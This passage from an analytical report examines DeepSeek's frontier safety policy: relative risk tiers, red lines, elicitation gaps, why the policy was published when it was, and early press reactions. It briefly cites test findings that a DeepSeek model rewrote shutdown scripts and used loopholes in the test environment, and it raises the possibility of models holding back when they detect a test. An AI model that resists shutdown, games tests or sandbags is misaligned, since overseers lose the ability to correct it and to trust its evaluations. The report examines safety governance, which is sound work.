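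DeepSeek distinguishes behaviour from capability. In an example reported by 刘, a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so is different from one that has both the ability and the tendency. The evaluators test for such tendencies in the second of their three questions, and the answer should affect their estimate of how likely a harm is. DeepSeek also promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. A bad result on shutdown could therefore stop the release of even an L1 model, but there is no reported rate at which it must. Nobody outside the ordinary release process would necessarily review that judgement for an L1 model.

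Treating the model as L1 is defensible if it is too weak to prevent people from switching it off. This is harder to defend if the model runs important software with broad permissions, because a single refusal to stop could do damage even if the model cannot escape or replicate. Once the weights are public, DeepSeek cannot control how people deploy the model.

Test results can also put a model in the wrong tier. *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) reports that V4 Pro 0813 tended to search directly for answers or use loopholes in the test environment as shortcuts. Such shortcuts may make a model seem more skilled than it is, and a model may seem less skilled if it recognises a test and holds back.

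### How the policy compares with other frameworks

Press accounts describe at least a partial commitment on eight of the nine elements that METR found in frontier safety frameworks.

| Element | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Partial: tiers relative to other models, and red lines without published numbers |
| Model weight security | General promise to guard against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release |
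| Deployment mitigations | Safety training, guardrails on hosted services, licence and usage terms |
| Conditions for halting deployment | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable; L3 weights withheld without a safety margin |
| Conditions for halting development | None reported |
| Full capability elicitation | Partial: tests without guardrails |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Before deployment or release |
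| Accountability | Ethics committee, and separate evaluation and release teams |
| Updating | Partial: a framework meant to evolve, with no reported schedule |

DeepSeek says its framework covers a model's whole life, but the reported consequences of a bad result all concern release. This gap matters for loss of control because a model that can improve itself or deceive its developers may be dangerous inside the company before anyone considers releasing it. Two American developers had recently gone further in practice. 刘 reports that OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January.

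The commitment on elicitation is also incomplete. None of the press accounts says that DeepSeek will try fine-tuning a model for dangerous tasks, or giving it better tools, before release. This omission matters more for a company that publishes weights than for one that only hosts its models.

After release, DeepSeek will monitor news and research about its models and accept reports through a public contact channel. It can use this information in decisions about the next model. Its terms of use forbid attacks, but they are unlikely to stop an attacker who already has the weights.

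DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analyses of the safety margin, according to ChinaTechNews. Reviewers have also criticised American companies for vague thresholds. The lack of published analysis matters most for L3, where the decision to release the weights depends on a safety margin that DeepSeek records internally. Two careful experts could disagree about that margin after seeing the same test results, and outsiders would see only the reasons that DeepSeek chose to put in the model card. Outsiders also cannot check whether the full policy gives the experts more precise instructions, because DeepSeek has published only a summary.

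### The case for and against relative tiers

DeepSeek uses its tiers to assess how much risk a new release adds. If anyone can already download a model better at writing malicious software, an attacker has little reason to use a weaker one. Withholding the weaker model would then do little for security, and would keep it from researchers and small companies that could use it safely.

A fixed threshold can give odd results in that situation. Suppose every developer had promised in 2024 to withhold any model above a certain hacking score, and one company later released a model well above it. The others would keep withholding weaker models even though the danger they meant to prevent had long since arrived.

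DeepSeek also counts defensive benefits. ChinaTechNews reports that these include letting security teams run an open model on their own computers and letting the open-source community build safety tools with it. A hospital or bank, for example, might want to search its private code for flaws without sending the code to another company. This argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A model that helps someone make a pathogen in weeks may also help researchers design a vaccine, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

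Like Moonshot's limit on hacking ability, the thresholds for relative tiers rise whenever rivals release stronger models. In the worked example, the original model scored 78 for cyberattacks and DeepSeek withheld its weights. If the leading hosted model later improved from 75 to 85, the withheld model would become L2. If another company then released an open-weight model that scored 80, the withheld model would become L1, even though its hacking ability had not changed.

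Small increases can also add up. If the strongest open model scores 66 for danger, and five companies in turn each release a model four points above the strongest open one at the time, the last model scores 86, even though each company added only four points. DeepSeek's evaluators record a model's cumulative contribution, which suggests that the company has considered this problem, but there is no reported limit on how large that contribution may become.

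L1 has a more basic weakness. If the strongest open-weight model has already crossed one of DeepSeek's red lines, a new DeepSeek model just below it would be L1, so DeepSeek would not have to do the red-line analysis that might reveal the problem. The more reckless the best open competitor has been, the less likely DeepSeek's procedure is to require that analysis. The general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk could still prevent the release.

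If other companies instead withhold the weights of their strongest models, the open-weight standard stays the same, and DeepSeek's next model reaches L2 sooner. The policy therefore makes DeepSeek more cautious when its competitors are.

Hosted models are difficult to use as a standard because their guardrails may hide part of what they can do. If a rival's model refuses to write malicious code, DeepSeek may underestimate that model's ability. DeepSeek's own model would then appear to catch up and enter L3 too soon, which is the safer mistake. The comparison is less cautious in another way, because an L2 model may come close to the leading hosted models in a dangerous skill and circulate without their guardrails.

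### Why DeepSeek published in December

DeepSeek may have written the framework well before it released the summary. The summary describes an internal framework, and DeepSeek had set up the ethics committee before announcing it. If the 2025 press report of an unpublished risk evaluation was right, some of the work was more than a year old. The events of late November could have affected the publication date but probably didn't change much of the content.

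Concordia AI's evaluation has the closest documented connection to the policy of any possible influence. It came out eight days earlier and shares some of the policy's vocabulary. DeepSeek's new model cards must also summarise any outside evaluations. 程 treats the two publications as part of a series of recent safety measures by the company. The evaluation may not have led to the policy, though. DeepSeek could have decided months earlier to commission an evaluation and publish a policy, and finished both at about the same time.

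Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba had all limited the hacking abilities of new models by mid-November, before DeepSeek's policy came out, and DeepSeek may have felt pressure to explain its own approach. But it seems to have started its work on systemic risk before any of the three announced restrictions. Concordia AI compared V4 Pro 0813 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, not with K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in late October, so the evaluators had probably chosen their models before that launch.

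The autumn's AI-driven cyberattacks made a policy more urgent. 程 points out that models can now find vulnerabilities and complete complex network tasks on their own, while companies' testing, approval and response procedures have not kept up. This is a good reason for rules on hacking, but it explains less well why DeepSeek's policy also covers chemical weapons and large-scale manipulation.

American developers announced their own measures in the same weeks. On 30 November, according to 刘, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. On 1 December, 程 reports, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would slow down to work on protecting their weights and on alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend. DeepSeek published its 12-page policy two days later. It could hardly have written the policy and agreed it across seven kinds of team in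 that time, but it could have released a finished one earlier than planned.

The Chinese government's position gave DeepSeek a more lasting reason to publish, to show officials that it could hold back dangerous weights itself. The export controls proposed in October had raised fears abroad that China would cut off its open models. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was still allowing models out but making clear that it could stop them.

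DeepSeek's wording fits this motive. Webster notes that China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", and DeepSeek likewise presents its policy as a way to manage risk and preserve the value of openness. But a company could use the same wording to reassure customers or its own researchers, and no DeepSeek official has publicly connected the policy to the proposed controls. The link to the US-China talks in September is weaker still, since none of the detailed press accounts of the policy mentions them.

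### Early reactions

The first published reactions came mostly from journalists, and several doubted that DeepSeek would follow the policy under pressure. 刘 wrote that it remained to be seen whether AI companies would strictly keep safety promises they had written themselves, especially when safety conflicted with commercial interests. 程 called the policy only a starting point and said the real tests were whether DeepSeek would keep testing without guardrails, how it would quantify the safety margin, and whether it could respond quickly to warning signs after a release.

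ChinaTechNews wrote that, under the policy, users abroad can continue to run DeepSeek's models privately under the MIT licence, but the most capable ones may be available only as a hosted service. It added that organisations subject to rules such as the EU's AI Act may still need to test downloaded models themselves before using them in high-risk applications.

Chinese state media were more favourable. In the Global Times, Ma presented DeepSeek's policy and MiniMax's restrictions as parts of one trend, which, according to an expert cited in a subheading, highlighted Chinese companies' responsibility in safety governance. The article grouped DeepSeek with companies that had delayed releasing their weights. MiniMax had delayed releasing the weights of M4, but there were no reports that DeepSeek had yet withheld a model under its new policy.
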